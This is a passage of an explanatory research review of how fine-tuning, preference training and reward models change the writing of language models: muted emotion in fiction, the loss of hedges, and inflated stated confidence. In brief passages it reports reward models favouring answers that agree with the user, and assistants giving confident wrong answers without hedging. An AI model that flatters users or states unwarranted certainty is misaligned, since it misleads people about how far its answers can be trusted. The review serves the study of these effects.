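The classifier gives each sentence one label, whatever its length, and a longer sentence has more room for an angry or surprised phrase. Judging from the average lengths of the *New Yorker* continuations, the base model wrote about 41 words per sentence, compared with about 23 after supervised fine-tuning and 15 after preference optimisation. The *New Yorker* authors wrote about 16. The researchers set the software to choose unlikely words more often than the model's probabilities implied, which may have made the base model ramble.

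Some of the fall in high-intensity sentences at both stages may therefore come from shorter sentences. Li and colleagues adjusted for the number of sentences in a continuation but not for the number of words in each. Sentence length can't explain the gap between the finished model and the authors, because their sentences are about equally long. In the amateur collections, preference optimisation barely changed sentence length but reduced the share of high-intensity sentences by 4 to 7 points.

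The results also depend on how much of the story the model had seen. When it had seen only 40% of a *New Yorker* story, 42.5% of the sentences it wrote after supervised fine-tuning were high-intensity, close to the human authors' 42.0%. When it had seen 90%, the figure was 29.2% against the authors' 39.5%, about half of the finished model's gap. The finished model stayed between 19% and 22% however much it had seen. The evidence that the finished model is muted is therefore stronger than the evidence for how much each of the two earlier stages contributed.

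### Why *New Yorker* stories lose more

The finished model wrote nearly the same share of high-intensity sentences whichever collection it was continuing:

| Collection | Authors (%) | Base model (%) | After supervised fine-tuning (%) | After preference optimisation (%) | After reinforcement learning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The New Yorker* | 41.0 | 79.2 | 36.6 | 22.0 | 20.7 |
| Tell Me a Story | 26.5 | 44.9 | 24.3 | 20.3 | 19.5 |
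| StoryStar | 23.2 | 33.4 | 25.5 | 18.4 | 17.3 |

The share of high-intensity sentences differs between collections by about 18 points in the authors' text and by about 3 in the finished model's. *New Yorker* stories lose the most because they start furthest from the level the model settles at. They lose half of their high-intensity sentences, while the amateur stories lose about a quarter. If the model toned down every story by the same proportion as the amateur ones, the *New Yorker* stories would end near 31%.

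For StoryStar, 38.8% of the finished model's sentences were neutral, compared with 38.6% of the authors'. A researcher who studied only amateur fiction might have concluded that post-training hardly neutralizes emotion. The pattern resembles the one in rephrased tweets, where strong feelings moved towards neutral.

Measurements of style support this explanation. On Li and colleagues' measure of stylistic distance, the human collections were up to 0.61 apart, while the finished model's continuations of them were at most 0.01 apart. Training moved the continuations away from the style of the *New Yorker* authors but closer to that of the Tell Me a Story writers. The smaller emotional gap for amateur stories therefore shows only that they already resembled what the model writes by default, not that it adapted to them better. The model wrote in this default style despite the prompt's instruction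 to "Maintain the same tone, style, and narrative voice throughout."

The finished model also moved between topics in more even steps than the authors did. In one amateur story, a snorkeler is floating on gentle waves and wishing the moment would last when the boat's bell rings for lunch: "Clang! Clang! Ugh!" The finished model instead had a shadow appear on the seabed and built suspense steadily. The author's interruption brings in surprise and annoyance, while the model's version brings in fear, which fits the changes in the labels. Li and colleagues chose the example to illustrate the difference, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

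Sui (2026), in *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, found a similar difference between collections using another measure. "Uncertainty" in the title means how hard the next words are to predict, not hedging. Sui used the word probabilities of 28 models to compare each author's next sentence with the one the model wrote. The authors' sentences were less predictable, and the gap was wider for *The New Yorker* than for Tell Me a Story, and wider for assistants than for their base models. *Spoiler Alert* (2026) found that professional stories keep their tension as the ending approaches, while models' stories become predictable well before it. A predictable story can still be emotional, but it will probably contain fewer surprises.

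### How much the change of prompt contributed

The base model received only the opening of the story. The three later versions received the same opening in a chat format, with instructions to finish the story at about the length of the author's ending. The first step in the tables therefore combines the effects of new training and a new prompt.

To separate the effect of the instructions from that of fine-tuning, Li and colleagues gave the base model the same instructions as plain text. For the *New Yorker* stories, this lowered the high-intensity share from 79.0% to 68.9%. After supervised fine-tuning, the share was 36.5% on the same stories, so the instructions account for about 10 points of the 42.5-point drop. For the amateur stories, the instructions changed the share by less than 2 points.

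The control is incomplete because it left out the chat format and because instructions may have more effect on a model trained to follow them. Neither problem affects comparisons among the three later versions, which all received the same prompt.

### Other models end closer to human authors

Li and colleagues also compared the base model and the finished assistant in three other model families, without the stages in between. In all nine comparisons, the assistant wrote a smaller share of high-intensity sentences than its base model, although some of the falls were only 1 to 3 points. The comparison with human authors came out differently. The table shows the assistant's share minus the authors', in percentage points:

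| Assistant | *The New Yorker* | Tell Me a Story | StoryStar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | −20.3 | −7.0 | −5.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | −2.1 | +3.7 | +6.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.3 | +2.5 | +2.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.9 | +30.5 | +33.2 |

Only Olmo ended far below the authors. The other assistants nearly matched the *New Yorker* authors and exceeded the amateurs, and Llama's share was more than twice the amateurs'. The evidence that post-training reduces these emotions relative to a base model is fairly general, but the evidence for fiction less emotional than human writing comes mainly from Olmo. All of these models are small compared with leading commercial assistants, which the experiment did not include.

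### Neutral sentences that may still carry feeling

A writer can show an emotion without naming it. *StoryScope* (2026) found that AI fiction conveyed emotion through physical sensations and bodily metaphors 81% of the time and named the feeling directly 8% of the time, compared with 38% and 29% for human fiction. If a model replaces "She was furious" with "She set the cup down very carefully", a classifier may label the sentence neutral even though a reader still senses anger.

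Li and colleagues argue that the classifier's errors can only make the gap look smaller, because they affect human and model text equally. In a simulation with the classifier's error rates, a true gap of 20 points shrank to about 10. But the argument depends on the classifier missing emotion equally often in both kinds of text, which may not be the case if models express emotion less directly. The researchers also repeated the *New Yorker* analysis using the classifier's probabilities for all 28 labels instead of only the most likely label. The gap fell from 20.3 to 16.9 points, so cases where two or more labels were almost equally likely explain only a small part of it.

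A better check would have people label sentences without knowing whether an author or the finished model wrote them. The researchers also didn't ask anyone whether the stories felt flat. Low-key narration can be moving, so the counts don't show that readers felt less.

### The training data and rewards

The experiment shows at which stages the labels changed, but not what in the training changed them. Li and colleagues list several possible causes, including that the people who rate answers may prefer conventional stories, but they test none of them.

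The developers' report, *Olmo 3* (2025), makes a direct effect of human taste unlikely for this model, because the pairs of answers used for preference optimisation came from other models. In some pairs, a large Qwen model wrote the preferred answer and a tiny one wrote the rejected answer. In others, a GPT model judged which answer was better. Human taste could still have had an indirect effect through the training of those models. The report also shows that supervised fine-tuning of the assistant started from a version already trained on examples of step-by-step reasoning, so the first step in Li and colleagues' tables includes two rounds of training.

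The training data can matter as much as the method. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared two versions of a smaller Olmo 3 model that went through the same three training stages with different data. They measured how much each version's answers to the same prompt varied in meaning. The version trained to reason step by step lost 62% of the base model's variety in supervised fine-tuning and 4% in preference optimisation. The version trained as an ordinary assistant lost 38% and 23% in the same two stages.

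The effect of each stage may also depend on model size. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured how far each stage narrowed the range of likely continuations when Olmo 2 models wrote stories. In the model with 7 billion parameters, supervised fine-tuning reduced the range by 42.3% and preference optimisation by 20.5%. In the model with 13 billion, preference optimisation had the larger effect, reducing it by 25.6% compared with 14.9% for supervised fine-tuning.

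These results concern variety rather than emotion, but they are a reason not to assume that preference optimisation would mute other models' fiction as it did Olmo's. Olmo's training data is public, so researchers could repeat that stage with angrier and more surprising stories among the preferred answers and see whether the emotion returns.

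## Raters, reward models and other explanations for the change in wording

The fiction experiment showed at which stages of training hostile and surprised sentences became rarer, but it did not measure hedges. The best-known explanation for the loss of hedges is that the people who rate models' answers dislike hedging, so models trained on their ratings learn to hedge less. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) supports this explanation with evidence from finished models, a reward model and the raters' choices. The paper focuses on preference training, which here means any training on choices between answers, with or without a reward model.

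### Hedges and boosters before and after preference training

Zhou and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with 49 different prompts, 40 of which asked for some expression of certainty. They compared three versions of GPT-3: a base model, one after supervised fine-tuning and one after reinforcement learning on human preferences. The first two used more hedges than boosters, but the third did the opposite. Llama 2 showed the same reversal between its base models and assistants, although that comparison can't separate the effect of preference training from that of supervised fine-tuning.

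Most of the prompts asked for a marker of certainty, so the results show whether a model picks a hedge or a booster when it has to use one. They are weaker evidence of how often it hedges unprompted. Six of the nine assistants in the main experiment used significantly more boosters than hedges, but the smallest Llama 2 assistant and Claude Instant, a light version of Claude, used more hedges.

### What the raters and the reward model preferred

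The researchers then tested a public reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source project. They used it to score replies to questions about capital cities. The replies contained 30 common phrases, such as "I think it's". The researchers also counted hedges and boosters in four datasets used to train the reward model, each made up of pairs of chosen and rejected texts.

| Wording | Average reward score | Found in chosen texts (%) | Found in rejected texts (%) |
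|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | 4.03 | – | – |
| Booster | 0.82 | 2.72 | 2.95 |
| Hedge | −1.86 | 4.47 | 5.02 |

Hedges and boosters were both slightly more common in the rejected texts. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than boosted ones. They chose plain texts 9% more often than boosted ones. The raters therefore mildly disliked hedges but did not favor emphasis. The reward model gave its highest scores to plain statements.

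Plain statements still sound sure to readers. In another experiment, 25 people saw the beginning of an AI's answer to a hard question about a capital city and decided whether to rely on it or look up the answer themselves. They relied on plain answers nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on boosted ones. When the AI hedged, they looked up the answer about 90% of the time.

The counts from the raters don't control for the quality of the texts. In the multiple-choice experiment, 53% of the answers with boosters were correct, compared with 32% of those with hedges. If hedged texts in the rating datasets also had more errors on average, raters may have rejected them for those errors rather than for the hedging. OpenAI and Meta didn't use this reward model to train the models in the comparison, so the link between its scores and those models' wording is an inference.

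### How a score becomes a habit

When a reward model learns from such pairs, the difference between two scores usually sets the probability that a rater would choose text A over text B:

P(A chosen) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score A − score B))

The plain statements scored 5.89 points higher than the hedged ones. According to this formula, raters should choose the plain version 99.7% of the time, but in the datasets they preferred it only slightly. Even if "9% less often" means 45.5% against 54.5%, a score difference of about 0.2 would be enough to predict that split.

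Part of this mismatch comes from the test, since a short reply about a capital city gives the reward model little to judge besides the hedge. But reward models may also turn weak patterns in their training data into much stronger preferences, as *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) argues from a comparison of people's and reward models' preferences for features such as length and vagueness.

Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring wording more common. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, and in the ideal case the result is

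new share ∝ old share × e^(score ÷ β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty, and a smaller β lets the model change more. Suppose that a model starts with 40% plain answers, 20% boosted and 40% hedged, and that they receive the scores above. The values of β here are invented:

| Wording | Before training (%) | After, with β = 4 (%) | After, with β = 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | 40 | 68.8 | 86.7 |
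| Booster | 20 | 15.4 | 8.7 |
| Hedge | 40 | 15.8 | 4.6 |

Boosters and hedges both become rarer, but hedges decline faster. With β = 2, a model that used twice as many hedges as boosters ends up using about half as many, the reversal that Zhou and colleagues found. The same arithmetic predicts a loss of both kinds of marker, as in the student essays that Gemini polished and the essays that ChatGPT wrote from scratch. It does not predict the results for GPT-5.4, which weakened scientific findings more often than it strengthened them when it rewrote them as news. Either the rewards for that model were different or something else outweighed them.

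### Newer reward models still penalise hedges

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of hedging from that of answer quality by changing only the hedge. The study tested five reward models, including OpenAssistant's and several near the top of a public ranking. Each model scored the same answer twice, once with the opening "The answer is" and once with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is".

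A good reward model should rank a direct correct answer first, followed by a hedged correct one, a hedged wrong one and a direct wrong one. All five reward models ranked direct wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. When the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong answer fell by 22.6% on average.

This is stronger evidence than the word counts because the hedge was the only difference between the two forms. But "I'm not entirely sure" is an admission of doubt at the start of a reply, and a reward model that penalises it may not penalise "may" in the middle of a medical sentence. Researchers could easily check this by scoring pairs of rewrites that differ only in such a word.

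The penalty can also be removed. Fein and colleagues averaged each reward model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while reading) separately for hedged and direct answers, and used the difference between the two averages as a direction that represents hedging. Before computing each answer's score, they subtracted the component of its activations along this direction. The reward models then gave higher scores to direct answers on questions where they could already distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, and to hedged answers where they could not. Their general accuracy did not drop significantly.

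Efforts to stop models from rambling may further discourage hedging. Several newer reward models gave lower scores to long answers, even correct ones. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that a length penalty removes hedges in particular, because they add words and already score badly, but its experiments did not test this directly.

### Stated confidence in base models and assistants

If preference training inflates certainty, assistants should sound surer than their base models without being right more often. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) compared three base models with their assistants on multiple-choice questions, asking the model after each answer for the probability that the answer was correct. The table gives percentages for the base model and then the assistant. Calibration error is the gap between stated confidence and accuracy within each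 group of answers given with similar confidence, averaged across the groups.

| Model | Questions | Stated confidence | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | School science | 49.6 → 60.4 | 80.6 → 81.6 | 35.3 → 22.8 |
| | Academic subjects | 59.8 → 68.7 | 71.8 → 71.7 | 40.8 → 29.8 |
| | Common sense | 27.4 → 39.0 | 85.2 → 82.5 | 59.1 → 47.0 |
| Mistral 7B | School science | 76.6 → 93.8 | 80.1 → 83.4 | 10.8 → 11.9 |
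| | Academic subjects | 84.9 → 91.5 | 59.6 → 59.7 | 36.6 → 35.4 |
| | Common sense | 47.9 → 92.2 | 57.4 → 69.2 | 24.9 → 27.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | School science | 49.2 → 90.4 | 82.2 → 82.2 | 33.0 → 8.5 |
| | Academic subjects | 48.2 → 91.8 | 64.1 → 68.4 | 16.6 → 23.7 |
| | Common sense | 46.8 → 91.1 | 70.8 → 75.9 | 24.0 → 15.9 |

Stated confidence rose in all nine comparisons, while accuracy mostly changed little. This increase did not always make the models overconfident. The Llama base model answered 82.2% of the science questions correctly but put its chances at 49.2%, so the assistant's estimate of 90.4% was much closer to the truth. Calibration error fell in six of the nine comparisons. It's unclear how meaningful a base model's stated confidence is, because it has had no training in answering questions about itself.

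The experiment measured confidence with numbers rather than hedges, and it treated all of post-training as one step. It also found that confidence and variety of wording don't change together. A model's five explanations for the same answer became more alike after post-training in every comparison, but the variety of word pairs within each explanation rose in some comparisons and fell in others. A single tendency towards bland, confident prose would not produce that pattern.

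### Preference-trained models that still hedge

Preference training does not simply remove hedges. In *Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations*, Tomani, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) counted hedge words in answers from Llama 2 base models and their preference-trained versions. Some of the questions, such as "What color iPhone did Einstein prefer?", had no answer.

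The hedge count separated unanswerable questions from answerable ones better for the preference-trained models than for the base models, scoring 0.75 versus 0.69 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With a suitable cutoff, it flagged about half of the unanswerable questions and wrongly flagged 10% of the answerable ones.

On ordinary questions, the preference-trained models' hedges hardly distinguished wrong answers from right ones. Their scores averaged 0.53 across five datasets, compared with 0.54 for the base models. The models seem to have learned to be cautious on some kinds of question, and raters can easily recognise and reward that caution. Recognising that a particular fact is wrong is harder for both raters and models. The researchers counted hedge words per answer, so a change in answer length could affect the comparison. A better score also doesn't show that the models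 hedged more overall.

More recent models have the same weakness. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 24.7% of wrong answers contained a hedge, compared with 11.1% of right ones. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% against 40.2%), but three-quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge. A score for certainty of wording separated right from wrong answers only slightly better than chance, at 0.56 on the same scale.

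### Base models that already differ from human writing

Preference training can't have caused a habit that base models already have. In *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, Mahapatra (2026) had 13 models write on topics such as remote work and climate change, then compared the frequencies of 24 stylistic features with those in large collections of human text. Base models also differed from the human text, and Mahapatra concludes that preference training does not create or worsen the difference.

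The data don't support a conclusion that firm. Only four base models had a matching assistant, and in three of these pairs the assistant was further from human text than the base model, by 138% to 1,194%. None of the differences was statistically significant, but a few extreme features dominate the averages, so a real effect could easily fail the test. One small assistant, for example, used headings about 2,100 times as often as the human texts did.

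Hedges changed far less than headings. The models used "might", "could", "possibly", "perhaps" and "maybe" at 83% of the human rate on average, and Gemini Flash used them at 134%. But the human texts were a mixture of everything in the training data, while the models were writing essays. A person's analysis of remote work would also differ from that mixture.

Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) made a fairer comparison and got a different result. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, they gave models the first 500 words of British texts from many genres and compared the models' continuations with the human ones. The base version of Llama 3.1 came closest, differing from the human continuations about as much as the two halves of a human text differ from each other. Most assistants differed more, usually because their style was less "involved" and more "informational".

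These labels come from a scheme that the linguist Douglas Biber published in 1988. It counts both hedges and emphatic words as features of the involved style, along with contractions, "I" and "you". A general shift towards informational prose would therefore remove both hedges and emphatic words, even if raters had no specific dislike of uncertainty.

The two studies disagree less than they seem to. A base model can pick up an author's style from 500 words of a memoir it is asked to continue. A one-line request for an analysis gives it only a genre, so it writes in the usual style of that genre. The assistants did worse than base models mainly at keeping to a style they had already been shown, which a rewrite also requires.

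### Genre, familiar wording, approval and the prompt

Genre is the first serious alternative to raters as an explanation for the change in wording. Mahapatra argues that requests to a chat model prompt formal, explanatory writing, which is only a small part of what the model learned from. If this were the main cause, a base model and its assistant would show the same certainty on the same task, and changing the genre would change the certainty. The second prediction fits the finding that models hedged more than Italian students when discussing both sides of a question and less when arguing for one. But in the continuation experiment, assistants departed further from the human style than base models did, which counts against the first prediction. Genre also can't explain why Gemini strengthened findings in news rewrites while GPT-5.4 weakened them.

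Raters might also prefer familiar wording, regardless of how certain it sounds. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) describes earlier evidence that, even among equally correct answers, raters favor those to which a base model assigns a high probability. A model trained on such choices would drop "may" where people usually leave it out, and keep or add it where they usually include it. This could explain why models remove hedges in some cases and add them in others. It also fits the finding that rewrites of scientific claims became more certain when the model always output the most likely word.

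The preference for familiar text may be hard to avoid even when models replace human raters, because model judges may share it. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) found that post-training makes a model's own writing more predictable but barely changes its preference for predictable writing when it acts as a judge.

However, assistants also overuse some unfamiliar words. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) had a small Llama base model and the assistant built from it complete thousands of medical abstracts. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the base model's text and 51.4 times in the assistant's. A preference for text that is likely under the base model would not produce that increase.

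To test whether raters could explain the change in wording, Juzek and Ward recruited people from countries in the Global South, where technology companies often hire raters. The participants compared 30 pairs of abstracts in which one version used more of the assistant's favored words. They chose that version in 52.4% of 4,039 ratings. However, the Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters* notes that they tended not to prefer texts with "nuanced", perhaps because it has become a known sign of ChatGPT.

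Training can magnify a preference as small as 52.4% to 47.6%. That split corresponds to a score difference of about 0.1, and with β = 0.05, the formula above would make the favored wording almost seven times as common relative to the alternative. The experiment doesn't show that this happened to Llama, and the two versions of an abstract could differ in ways other than the counted words. But it does show that raters' preferences can matter even when they are too weak for anyone to notice during rating.

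Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that training favors text most people find convincing. If so, models should soften claims that divide people and leave uncontroversial ones alone. The neutral essays about money fit this prediction, as does the loss of boosters from student essays on a smoking ban. The X-ray reports do not, because fluid around a lung is not a divisive subject, yet most models made those sentences more certain. Fein and colleagues found that reward models still favor answers that agree with the user, so training for approval might also lead a model to support one person's strong opinion instead of taking a middle position. A direct test would vary how much the raters disagreed with each other, which none of these experiments did.

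The last alternative explanation is the prompt. Removing "improve" from the prompt made almost no difference to the personal stories, so the request for improvement doesn't seem to explain most of the change in them. Other instructions have large effects, though. Milička and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 Turbo with a short instruction to continue the text in the same style, and again with the long set of instructions that ChatGPT used in 2023. With the long instructions, its style was closer to that of GPT-4 models than to its own style with the short one. Some of the apparent effect of training may therefore come from instructions that users never see. But prompts can't be the whole explanation, because models given identical prompts still changed the same essays differently.

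A penalty on hedges in preference training is the explanation with the most direct evidence, but that evidence comes from answers to factual questions. Genre and familiar wording are at least as plausible for rewriting. These explanations can also work together, since a rater who expects news to sound confident will reward a model for writing it that way.

### Training models to match their wording to their confidence

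If rewards helped to create the habit, different rewards should be able to change it. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, trained small models to attach a confidence score to each sentence. They gave a higher reward when the score matched the model's actual confidence, which they estimated from repeated answers, as Yona and colleagues did.

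"Metacognitive" refers to a second task, in which the model predicts what share of its own scores will match. The accuracy of this prediction is

Z = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)²

If the model predicts 0.9 and the actual share is 0.5, Z is 0.84. For answers whose scores matched better than average, the researchers multiplied that part of the training signal by 1 + Z, so the model learned most from good answers that it had also judged correctly.

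A separate model then turned the scores into words, choosing hedges suited to each score and editing the text to fit them in. The table shows how well expressed confidence matched actual confidence, averaged over ten sets of questions, where 1 is perfect:

| Version | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, scores only | 0.77 | 0.51 |
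| Metacognitive feedback, scores only | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Metacognitive feedback, scores turned into words | 0.82 | 0.83 |

Two much larger models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did worse, reaching 0.61 and 0.70 even with a prompt designed to help them express uncertainty. Accuracy also rose with training, from 31% to 41% for Llama and from 55% to 57% for Qwen. The training used only 2,000 questions from one dataset, but it also worked on other kinds of questions, including mathematics.

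Ordinary reinforcement learning with the same goal failed for Qwen, so rewarding accurate confidence is not always enough. The hedges came from the editing step. The experiment shows that a system with this step can learn to express uncertainty accurately, but not that the trained model would hedge well without it.

Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, reworded a model's answers without changing the model itself. In the most reliable version of their method, the model answers a question 20 times, and the share of answers with the most common meaning serves as its confidence. A formula fitted to questions with known answers corrects this figure for any tendency to be too sure or too doubtful. The system then looks up five hedging expressions that convey about the corrected level of confidence, and another model uses them to rewrite the answer.

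For example, if a model gives the same answer 18 times out of 20 but is right only 70% of the time in such cases, the system would look for phrases that readers take to mean about 70%, such as "probably". The researchers built the list of phrases by having three small models rate how sure each phrase sounds in many sentences.

Across five models and three sets of questions, the method reduced the gap between expressed confidence and accuracy by up to 58%. It also reduced a measure of how much the truth would surprise a reader who had trusted the wording. That measure fell by up to 66%, but by only 10% to 22% on academic questions, depending on how the system estimated confidence. The method still worked better than asking a model to hedge when unsure. Models rather than people judged how certain the results sounded, although the researchers checked those judges against human ratings.

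Both methods target the model's confidence or accuracy, but a rewrite has to match the author's certainty. A system would have to estimate how certain the source sounds and choose its wording to match. The look-up step could do this with little change because it needs only a given level of certainty to work from, but neither team tested it on human writing.
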